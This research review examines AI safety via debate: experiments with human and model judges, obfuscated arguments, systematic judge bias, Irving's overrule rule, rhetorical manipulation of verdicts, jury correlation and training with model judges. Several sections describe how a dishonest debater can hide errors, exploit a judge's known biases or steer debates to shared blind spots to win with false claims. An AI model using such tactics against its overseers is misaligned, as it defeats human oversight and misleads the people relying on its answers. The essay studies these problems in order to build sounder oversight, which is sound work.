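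A reasonable target is a judge error rate below 5%, measured separately for true and false answers. A study of 248 debates, 124 of each kind, would show this with 95% confidence if judges made at most two mistakes in each set of 124. At least 80% of the questions should have a stable enough argument. If the honest debater loses mainly because it has no such argument, even after training, the study would support Barnes's view that the new protocols leave the main problem unsolved. If stable arguments are common but judges still choose the wrong side, better protocols of this kind would not help much.

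If the dishonest model can't hide its errors, that result would apply only to models of similar ability, so the experimenters would have to repeat the study with stronger models. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for datasets of realistic alignment problems on which stronger models do no better, or even worse. Obfuscation could produce that pattern if the ability to hide errors grows at least as fast as the ability to find them.

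## What experiments with human judges found from 2022 to 2026

Experiments with human judges since 2022 have tested a simpler question, whether judges are right more often after a debate than with some other kind of help. The results range from no benefit to a gain of 28 percentage points. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the experimenters made sure that judges knew less than the debaters, and in what they compared debate with.

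### Hiding the text from the judge

To score a judge, an experimenter needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't. Experimenters can easily get such questions by creating an information gap, where the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. This makes the debaters experts on the text even if they are no cleverer than the judge.

Several of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. General knowledge doesn't help, because the stories are fiction. On the hard questions, most readers with only 45 seconds to look at the story chose a wrong answer, while readers without a time limit chose the right one. In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The true answer is delivering them unharmed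 to its masters, and the false answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters.

The first two experiments hid the text only partly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers. The workers alternated between three tasks: the story alone, the story with short extracts that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and the story with the extracts and a written argument for each answer. Workers were most accurate with the story and extracts but no arguments, and a quarter of them said in a later survey that they mistrusted the arguments.

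*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round in which professional writers attacked the earlier arguments, which had been written without rebuttals. The judges were the better-performing half of a group of 32, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time with only the extracts and the story. When the scoring encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. The arguments made no significant difference under either scoring rule.

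These results are weaker evidence against debate than the papers' titles suggest. The judges could search the story themselves, and the comparison condition also included evidence that writers had chosen for both sides, which is a large part of what a debate supplies. The experiments tested whether persuasive prose adds anything to that evidence, and found that it doesn't.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. At each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them in quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

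The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, with twice as much space per turn. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In about half of the consultancies they got wrong, judges never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate would have quoted it. The experiment was not fully controlled, because the debates began in February 2023 and the team didn't develop the consultancy condition until June. Any improvement the judges had made with practice by then would have favoured consultancy.

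### Debaters who argue better

Michael's team also had GPT-4 play the debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, which is no detectable difference. GPT-4 debated badly, and about 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, so an opponent could add little to help judges see through its false arguments.

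In the next experiment, model debaters did help judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. Each debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and a program again marked which quotations were genuine. The 21 human judges never saw the stories. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

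Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when judges read a fixed transcript (p = 0.001) and less certain when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges more accurate in debates. This is a little surprising, because Irving had come to think the 2018 rules were wrong to keep the judge silent. One possible reason is that judges answering a question about a short story are rarely confused in a way that only questioning the debaters could resolve.

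The paper's title refers to a trend that Khan and colleagues measured with model judges. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill. A GPT-4 Turbo judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. The human judges saw only one level of debater, so the experiment doesn't show that the trend holds for people. The human evidence comes from the 2023 study, where replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as debaters and consultants raised judges' accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. Neither change was statistically significant.

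Choosing the best of 16 drafts also selects only weakly for persuasiveness. A debater trained on millions of verdicts could discover kinds of argument that appear in none of the 16 drafts. When the human judges made mistakes, it was usually because the honest model had argued weakly or quoted the wrong passage, so better honest debaters might have raised the score. The experiment can't show how much the score would have fallen if the dishonest debaters had been better.

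### Judges who already have a view

People who judge real disputes often already have opinions about them, unlike people judging questions about a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which opinions are strong. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite, argued over three rounds about whether a claim was true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

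In 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% beforehand to 70.1% afterward. In 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference in final accuracy was significant. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. They started with the right answer and abandoned it in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Among the sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). A test of whether debate's lead differed between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). The study supports debate over consultancy for the whole sample, but doesn't establish that it works for the people whose beliefs were furthest from the evidence. Rahman and colleagues also tried climate claims, but only with model judges.

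The largest of these experiments is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). It used answers from 507 people, who each judged one dispute on one of ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns of at most 100 words each. In one dispute, the first debater said the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the second said the government had funded research into such flights and dropped it when they proved unworkable.

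The experimenters arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as the belief that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between the two specific statements once before the debate and again after it.

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% as 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. The result remained significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), which guards against chance findings. Among 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

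Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people who would later talk to one another, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who would later talk to two AI models. Neither gain was statistically significant after the correction (p = 0.118 and p = 1.0). All three groups had done the same thing up to that point, so their results can be combined. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 away from it. That change is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the benefit is probably real, but closer to 10 points than to 16. The main group's gain looks larger partly because its 92 members happened to start with such low accuracy.

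A significant gain after debate and no gain after consultancy don't by themselves show that debate is better. With groups of 92 and 80, a gap as large as that between 57.6% and 48.8% would appear by chance about one time in four. Comparing the changes in accuracy instead of the final figures gives stronger evidence (p is about 0.03 before any correction), but that result depends on the main group's low starting accuracy.

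Several other findings are also less firm than they look:

- **Benefit on related questions.** After reading a debate, 89 people answered a different question about the same topic, and 58.4% were right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the result was not distinguishable from guessing after correction, and the margin of error on the comparison with the main group runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better.
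- **Correcting false beliefs.** Accuracy among judges who began with a false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4% in the main group. This did not survive correction either (p = 0.163), and most of these judges were still wrong.
- **Discussion.** Talking to other people after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% instead of 63.0%, but made the judges more confident.

Human judges were most accurate overall under confidence-weighted voting, in which more confident judges' answers count for more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and the increase remained statistically significant after correction (p = 0.028). The researchers simulated the votes after the experiment by sorting existing answers into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. Because the result reuses many of the answers behind the other findings, it doesn't independently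 confirm them.

It is also roughly what arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time. A plain majority vote in the experiment was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence changed the number of correct groups by only two out of 72.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro's team also gave the debates to AI models. Most of the commercial models could already answer the questions correctly without any special instructions. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Three other commercial models hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

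Some of the small models' errors came from the order of the arguments rather than their quality. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in a similar test.

To imitate misinformed people, the researchers told the models what to believe about each topic. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 10, but had no significant effect on the other commercial models. Such an instruction is a poor substitute for a human belief. The models were told to answer from their assigned point of view but also to change their view if the debate gave good enough reasons, so a model that kept the false answer may have been following the first part of the instruction.

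Panels of models brought little improvement. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels also had varied personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or of personas was responsible.

The paper's title overstates the result, since some of the models did correct their judgements. Many of the uninstructed models also ended up far more accurate than the people. The experiment shows that a result for one judge, human or model, does not reliably predict the result for another.

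### Why the results differ

The table gives the main human results. The last column shows how accurate judges were in the comparison condition or before the debate.

| Study | Debaters | What judges could check | Sample | After debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | The story, for 90 seconds | 194 judges | No gain | Extracts alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | The story, for up to 5 minutes | 16 judges | 72.2% | 74.8% with extracts alone |
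| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly trained debaters | Genuine quotations | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 84% | 74% consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Genuine quotations | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 78% | 80% consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, best of 16 drafts | Genuine quotations | 953 judgements | 88% | 78% consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 448 debates, 448 consultancies | 70.1% | 60.0% consultancy, 63.2% before |
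| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Only what they already knew | 92 debate judges, 80 consultancy judges | 57.6% | 48.8% consultancy, 41.3% before |

Final accuracy roughly followed how much the judge could check. It was highest when the judge had quotations guaranteed to be genuine, lower with cited sources, and lowest when two models made opposing claims about aviation policy and the judge had to decide which sounded more likely. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove a causal link, but an experiment by Khan's team also suggests one. When they removed the quotations and left only the arguments, a model judge became less accurate. They warn that, without genuine quotations, a debater could invent a whole alternative story without the judge being able to tell.

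The story experiments favour debate more than many real uses would, because a program marks true quotations and so gives the honest side evidence that the dishonest side can't fake. An AI system that recommends a research plan has no equivalent, because the dispute is usually about what the evidence means rather than what a document says.

Debate's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. Judges in Khan's experiment were 28 points more accurate with debate than when guessing unaided, but only 10 points more accurate than with consultancy. Consultancy is harder to beat than unaided guessing because the judge hears from an expert, but easier to beat than it could be because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right exactly half the time. Michael's team chose consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training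 on human approval. A real assistant would probably be right more often, so debate's lead over it might be smaller.

Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points in all four comparisons other than the GPT-4 test, even though final accuracy ranged from 58% to 88%. The comparisons used different debaters, subjects and judges. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent helps, although the fourth result is uncertain on its own.

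Debate length probably explains less. Khan's model judge was most accurate after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found no difference between one and two turns, again with model judges. But none of these experiments used long debates. The transcripts people read were between 600 and about 1,000 words long.

### Whether anyone tested obfuscation

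None of these experiments gave a skilled debater a real chance to build an obfuscated argument. In the story experiments, both debaters could read the whole text, and a false claim about a 5,000-word story usually conflicts with some passage that a diligent opponent can find. In the 2026 experiment, the models argued about facts they had probably seen in training, so the honest debater knew which statement was false.

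The debates were also too short for two debaters, with 300 words each, to set out an argument as large as the physics trees that Barnes and Christiano drew, let alone dispute it branch by branch. The judges read everything the debaters wrote, so the debates didn't use recursion. Nobody tried prover-estimator debate or cross-examination either.

The debaters had little chance to discover the strategy. Michael's team ranked its human debaters on a leaderboard, which gave them a reason to win, but the stories offered easier ways to mislead. The model debaters followed written instructions and had no training on the judges' verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, and suggest that finding them may require AI systems that can debate well.

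They also use the word "obfuscating" for consultants who keep evidence from the judge. This is a different problem from the one in the 2020 trials, because an opponent can quote the missing evidence but can't point out an error that nobody has located.

The experiments therefore don't show how common obfuscation is. The 88% accuracy on story questions doesn't count against the problem. The 58% accuracy on technical questions isn't evidence for it either, because that result has simpler explanations, such as short debates and nothing to check.

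The error analysis bears on whether debate needs better rules or better evidence about judges, because researchers learned which rules to change by watching people judge. Judges got roughly two dozen of the 2023 human debates wrong. In a quarter of those, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Requiring a second round would address the first kind of mistake with little extra effort. The second kind might require better judges or a format that shows them less at a time.

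### Whether anyone demanded high reliability

Each of these experiments tested whether debate was significantly better than something else, the kind of test Barnes objected to. None set a minimum accuracy for debate, and none reached the 90% that Barnes's team had aimed for in 2020.

Some experiments achieved higher accuracy by discarding doubtful verdicts. When Khan's team kept only the judgements in which people were at least 75% confident, accuracy after fixed debates rose to 94%, and 65% of the questions remained. This could help in training, where a developer can skip questions that the judge finds hard. It worked less well in the 2023 human debates, where judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time, and in the 2026 experiment, where the most confident quarter or so of the judgements were 75% accurate.

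Judges also varied in accuracy. The two best judges in 2023 made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates, which is encouraging for Irving and Askell's idea of finding "superjudges". But the researchers picked out these two only after seeing the results, and even a pair chosen in advance could have a true error rate of up to 8% and still get 36 debates right by luck.

Some of the story questions are ambiguous, and a few have the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael's team estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that a judge could expect to score at most about 92.5%. An experiment with such questions can't show that debate is 99% reliable, however good the judges are.

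### What accuracy near 60% means

Judges in the main group of the 2026 study were right 57.6% of the time, with a margin of error from about 47% to 67%. The questions had two possible answers, so this result is compatible with guessing. The evidence that debate helped comes from how much each person improved on their earlier answer. Debate moved people towards the truth more often than away from it, but they remained far too unreliable for a single verdict to be trusted on an important question.

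A weak signal can still be useful for training. If honest debaters win 58.6% of the time on every question, honesty earns more reward than lying, and the noise averages out over enough debates. But the same average could arise if honest debaters always won on 58.6% of the questions and always lost on the other 41.4%. Training would then teach debaters to lie on the questions where honesty loses, and more debates would reinforce the lying.

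The 2026 data can't distinguish between these cases. The 324 people who read a debate and then answered the question under debate were spread over 100 disputes, or about three per dispute, which is far too few to show whether a particular lie usually wins.

A larger sample of the same design could settle this. About 65 judges per dispute are enough to distinguish one in which 60% of people side with the truth from one in which only 40% do, with a 5% chance of error. All 100 disputes would therefore require 6,500 people. Testing whether debate beats consultancy would take far fewer. If the true difference is the one observed, a study with about 490 people in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Both results would be useful, especially a list of the disputes where the lie wins, which would help researchers study why.

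To learn about obfuscation, however, researchers would have to spend the extra money on better-trained debaters and longer arguments. More judges would not make the debaters better at hiding errors, and the 6,500 people would be reading the same short exchanges, on questions the honest model can already answer correctly.

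## Systematic judge error and whether protocols can absorb it

If people could check every step of every argument, obfuscation would no longer be a problem, because someone would eventually find the false step and reject it. Systematic judge error would remain a problem, because judges would predictably approve the false step even after checking it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, read 24 debates in which their strongest model judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. Twelve were about logical reasoning, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge hadn't used that criticism. This differs from an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater has no particular flaw to point out. Kenton's team did not show that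 the judge's errors were predictable, but a debater who could predict them could exploit them to win.

### Judges who dislike bad news

Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable and those with a positive tone as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she chooses their tone.

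Suppose the main claim is that a hospital has reported the results of an operation correctly. Under the agreed rule, this is true if 90 of the 100 patients survived or, equivalently, if ten died. Steiner's judges accept the first wording and reject the second, regardless of how many patients survived. The stakes are 1/4 on the split and 1 on the human check, as in the earlier pull request example.

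Bob gives the main claim a probability of 60%. Alice says this is too high and offers a single subclaim, "Ten patients died." If Bob predicts the judge's answer and gives the subclaim 0%, he contradicts his 60%, and Alice gains 1/4 × 0.60 = 0.15. If he stays at 60%, the judge rejects the subclaim, and she gains 0.60. If Bob had started at 40%, Alice would have called that too low and written "Ninety patients survived", with the same result. Even if he had started at 50%, he would lose at least 0.125. Alice makes these gains whether or not the hospital's report is correct, so the rewards no longer favour the truth.

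Irving replied that systematic bias can make even a full evaluation wrong. A full evaluation follows every branch of the argument, like the procedure M in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Obfuscation only makes the result of debate differ from that of the full evaluation. With Steiner's judges, the full evaluation would also be wrong, because following every branch of the hospital's report would only add more of their wrong answers.

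### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving also pointed Steiner to an idea from the month before. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, had proposed a way to make the evaluation itself tolerate some errors. It assumes that judges are not wrong too often, but that nobody knows where their errors are. If H(x) is the judge's answer to question *x*, and μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

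P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Irving hopes that developers can deal with known errors in other ways.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions on which to overrule the judge, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate depends on one of these questions, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer. Alice wins only if her argument still succeeds with Bob's replacements.

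Suppose Alice's claim is false and she would win only because judges are wrong about certain questions. By assumption, those questions make up at most a fraction ε of the total, so Bob can choose exactly those and supply the right answers. But he can also supply wrong answers to questions that judges answer correctly, so an honest Alice loses too if her argument depends on a few human answers. Like the stability condition, this rule rejects some true claims to avoid rewarding false ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds if the answers to any fraction ε of the questions are wrong.

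Bob usually has far too many chosen questions to list. Irving's solution uses the idea behind cross-examination. Once the debaters have seen the main question, the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, the system asks Cliff whether to overrule that answer. It resets Cliff each time so that he can't adapt his policy to the course of the debate. It also asks him about random questions from μ to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often.

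Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to overrule, which could be very hard. Irving would like to construct Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same question. It is also unclear what the rule guarantees for debaters with limited computing power. Bob could then overrule only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, and the judge's real errors might not form such a set.

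The choice of μ matters as much as the size of ε. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask. Debaters who learn which ones could steer half of all debates towards them, and the judges would then be wrong half the time. Measuring the error rate on the questions that trained debaters reach would avoid this mismatch, and a developer can observe those questions. But they change whenever the debaters do, and we would still have to assume that judges are right about nearly all of them.

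### Choosing ε

Irving wants assumptions about people that are plausible to begin with, that experimenters can test, and that theorists can use to design good protocols. These requirements can conflict. Theorists could prove a great deal if they assumed that all human errors were random and independent, but their results wouldn't apply to real people. A psychologist's full list of human biases might be accurate without helping theorists prove anything.

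Wei Dai, who commented on the proposal, doubted that experimenters could test even this simple assumption. Many questions that people will want judged have no known answers to check the judges' answers against, so Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Irving suggested two ways. For some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can give better answers, and comparing these with the judges' answers gives some idea of ε, if the experimenter knows μ. Alternatively, a developer could raise ε until debate stopped making useful progress on a task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the most caution that still allows useful progress, which may be less than safety requires.

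Dai also asked which arguments could survive such errors, and gave a discouraging example. In it, the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one particular program. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overrule the judge on every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her answer without the judge.

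The same thing can happen with more ordinary evidence. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, so Bob has to overturn 17 of her answers to remove the majority. If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, he can overrule ten answers, and Alice wins. If μ covers a million questions, the same ε lets him overrule a thousand, which is enough for all 99 papers, and Alice loses with the same evidence.

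Irving's reply did not address this problem. Bob can target one program or one set of papers because he chooses his questions after learning what the debate is about. If he had to choose beforehand, he couldn't do this, but he might also miss the human errors that matter in that debate.

Roger Dearnaley, another reader, thought that developers needed a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under stress, and many of those mistakes are close to random. Manipulation, however, causes errors in a direction the manipulator chooses. If Dearnaley is right, ε depends on both the judges and how well the debaters can manipulate them.

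### How far rhetoric can move a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater can gain by changing how it presents its case. Two language models argued about detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They worked from the same facts and were told not to invent any. In most debates, one side also used a technique aimed at a known bias. It arranged information to anchor the judge's view early, made its case longer, or used fallacies or professional jargon.

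The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom read one of 68 debates and named the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). Switching a technique from one debater to the other therefore moved verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment can't show which of them work.

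Liu and colleagues had also selected the debates. Six language models judged each manipulated version first, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result therefore overstates what the same techniques would achieve without selection. A trained debater may still have a larger effect, because training would try far more versions and could use verdicts from the judges the debater was meant to influence.

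The design also made manipulation easier because the researchers rewrote the speeches of the side that used the technique but left its opponent's unchanged. In a real debate, the opponent could have named the fallacy or explained the jargon. Lengthening a speech also meant adding another supporting reason, so that technique changed the content as well as the style.

The researchers gave the techniques equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the 8.6-point shift towards whichever side used them doesn't show that false claims have an advantage. If training taught both debaters the same techniques, the effects might cancel out. A liar gains only if a technique works better for false claims than for true ones. Fallacies may well do so, since a debater with good evidence has less need of them, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

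Liu and colleagues also told the models which techniques to use, so the study didn't test whether models would discover those techniques in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on training models with AI feedback, gives some reason to expect that they would. It notes that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

Two other results could help with protocol design, but both have weaknesses. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may partly come from two of the stories being easier. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting a technique might protect people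 from it, but the judges were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

### Trusting the model's answer

Judges can also lean towards an answer before a debate begins. In *Confirmation Bias*, an AAAI paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, were told its answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online.

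On average, this research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of the participants received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its work. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time.

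Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right. That is good evidence only if they would probably have found a contradiction had the model been wrong, and in this experiment they often wouldn't have. Experts reviewed GPT-4's lists of suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

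Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and they say little can be concluded about stronger methods from their results. An honest opponent could point out the contradiction that their participants missed. This may be why, in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream views gave up correct answers less often after debates than after consultancies. But an opponent can point out a flaw only if it knows where the flaw is, so this remedy is weakest against obfuscated arguments.

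Hiding the model's answer might not remove the bias either, since a judge may guess what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The system has been right about most other things, so the judge may believe it before hearing any argument.

### Debate by jury

Voudouris (2026), in the Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argued that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots and proposed juries as a partial remedy. Several judges together may have fewer blind spots than one. Juries help when the jurors' errors are only weakly correlated, but if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error.

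Suppose nine jurors are each right 70% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on the one question in ten that touches a bias they share. Apart from that bias, they err independently. Overall, a single juror is right 66% of the time, and a majority of the nine is right about 82% of the time. But on the questions that touch the bias, a dishonest debater beats a single juror 70% of the time and the jury 90% of the time, so a dishonest debater who could steer every debate to those questions would prefer to face the jury.

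An experiment with randomly drawn questions would yield the 82% without revealing this. Carro and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Voting made groups of people more accurate, but the debaters argued for fixed statements. They cite a written analysis by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, who argue that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not only on average.

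Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in panels of language models. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of γ, then *N* judges are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent ones, as *RoPoLL* (2026) explains for panels that average their scores. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of further judges like these would be worth more than about 4.8. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model was more accurate than the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted its judgement with weaker votes that repeated one another.

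Discussion among judges can make shared errors worse. Carro and colleagues gave some judges in their model panels false beliefs and others true ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, correct judges in the minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while incorrect judges in the minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from different models with varied personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. Diverse panels therefore seem safer if the judges are allowed to confer.

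For a human jury, a low average correlation between jurors' errors might not be enough. Nine people with different backgrounds may make unrelated mistakes on most questions and still all prefer the cheerful wording of the hospital's results. An experimenter would have to measure the correlation on the questions that debaters choose once they have learned what persuades the jury.

### Turning a measured bias into a rule

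Some biases are simple enough for a protocol to correct once someone has measured them. The protocol could ask Steiner's judges each final question in both a cheerful and a gloomy wording, and count their answer only if it is the same both times. The judges would contradict themselves about the hospital's patients, so that debate would end without a result. Alice would gain nothing from choosing the tone, but a protocol with too many such draws would be useless for training. Similarly, running each debate in both speaking orders would deal with a preference for the first speaker.

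A theorist could prove that the double wording works, assuming that only tone misleads judges. An experimenter could test that assumption by looking for questions on which people give the same wrong answer to both wordings. If there are many, the theorem is of little use and the theorist needs a different assumption. The experiment also depends on the theory, because without it the experimenter wouldn't know to measure agreement between the two wordings.

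The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured can't serve as ε, because it is an average over four stories, with techniques that the researchers chose. Irving's rule requires an upper limit on the share of questions that judges get wrong after debaters have learned where to steer them. To estimate it, experimenters could train debaters, take a random sample of the questions on which their debates end, and compare the judges' answers with those of a larger team of experts with much more time. If the two agreed on all of 3,000 questions, and the experts were right, the experimenters could be 95% confident that the judges' error rate on such questions was below 0.1%. Further training would change the questions, so the experimenters would have to repeat the measurement.

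AISI suggests using human participants where models aren't yet capable enough to carry out a protocol, and starting with small trials to improve the design of such experiments. For example, people could play Bob under Irving's rule, and experimenters could see whether these players overrule answers the judges got wrong or waste their allowance on correct ones.

Even a good estimate of ε wouldn't reduce the black-box lower bound on the number of questions a protocol needs, and the estimate would be misleading if the experts shared the judges' bias. For example, experts on AI safety could be just as hopeful about a new scheme as the judges, and their agreement would make ε look small.

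## Whether training models with model judges can replace human studies

Some researchers think debate needs training runs more than it needs theorems or human judges. They want to train models to debate in front of a weaker model that acts as the judge, and see what strategies the debaters learn. Debate is a way of training models, so a debater may discover its most damaging strategies only after thousands of rewarded attempts. People who play a few dozen games may never find them, and a proof that a good equilibrium exists doesn't show that training will reach it.

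### The argument for training first

A Google DeepMind team makes this argument in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post introducing the paper of the same title. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses a model's verdicts as the reward in place of human ratings. The team wants a model that gives good answers by itself, so after training it keeps only the first debater's opening answer and discards the rest of the debate. A debate that helps the judge but doesn't improve the opening answers has therefore failed by the team's standard.

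The team also suspects that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something else in training prevents this. Prompting models to debate without training them applies very little optimisation pressure.

People are too slow to judge whole training runs. In 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues trained debaters on about 51,000 debates for an estimated $250 in computing. Human judges in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes per debate, so judging 51,000 debates at that pace would take roughly 9,400 hours. DeepMind's team therefore expects developers to use current models as judges when they train the next ones. People would write the debate's rules, audit the results and revise the rules.

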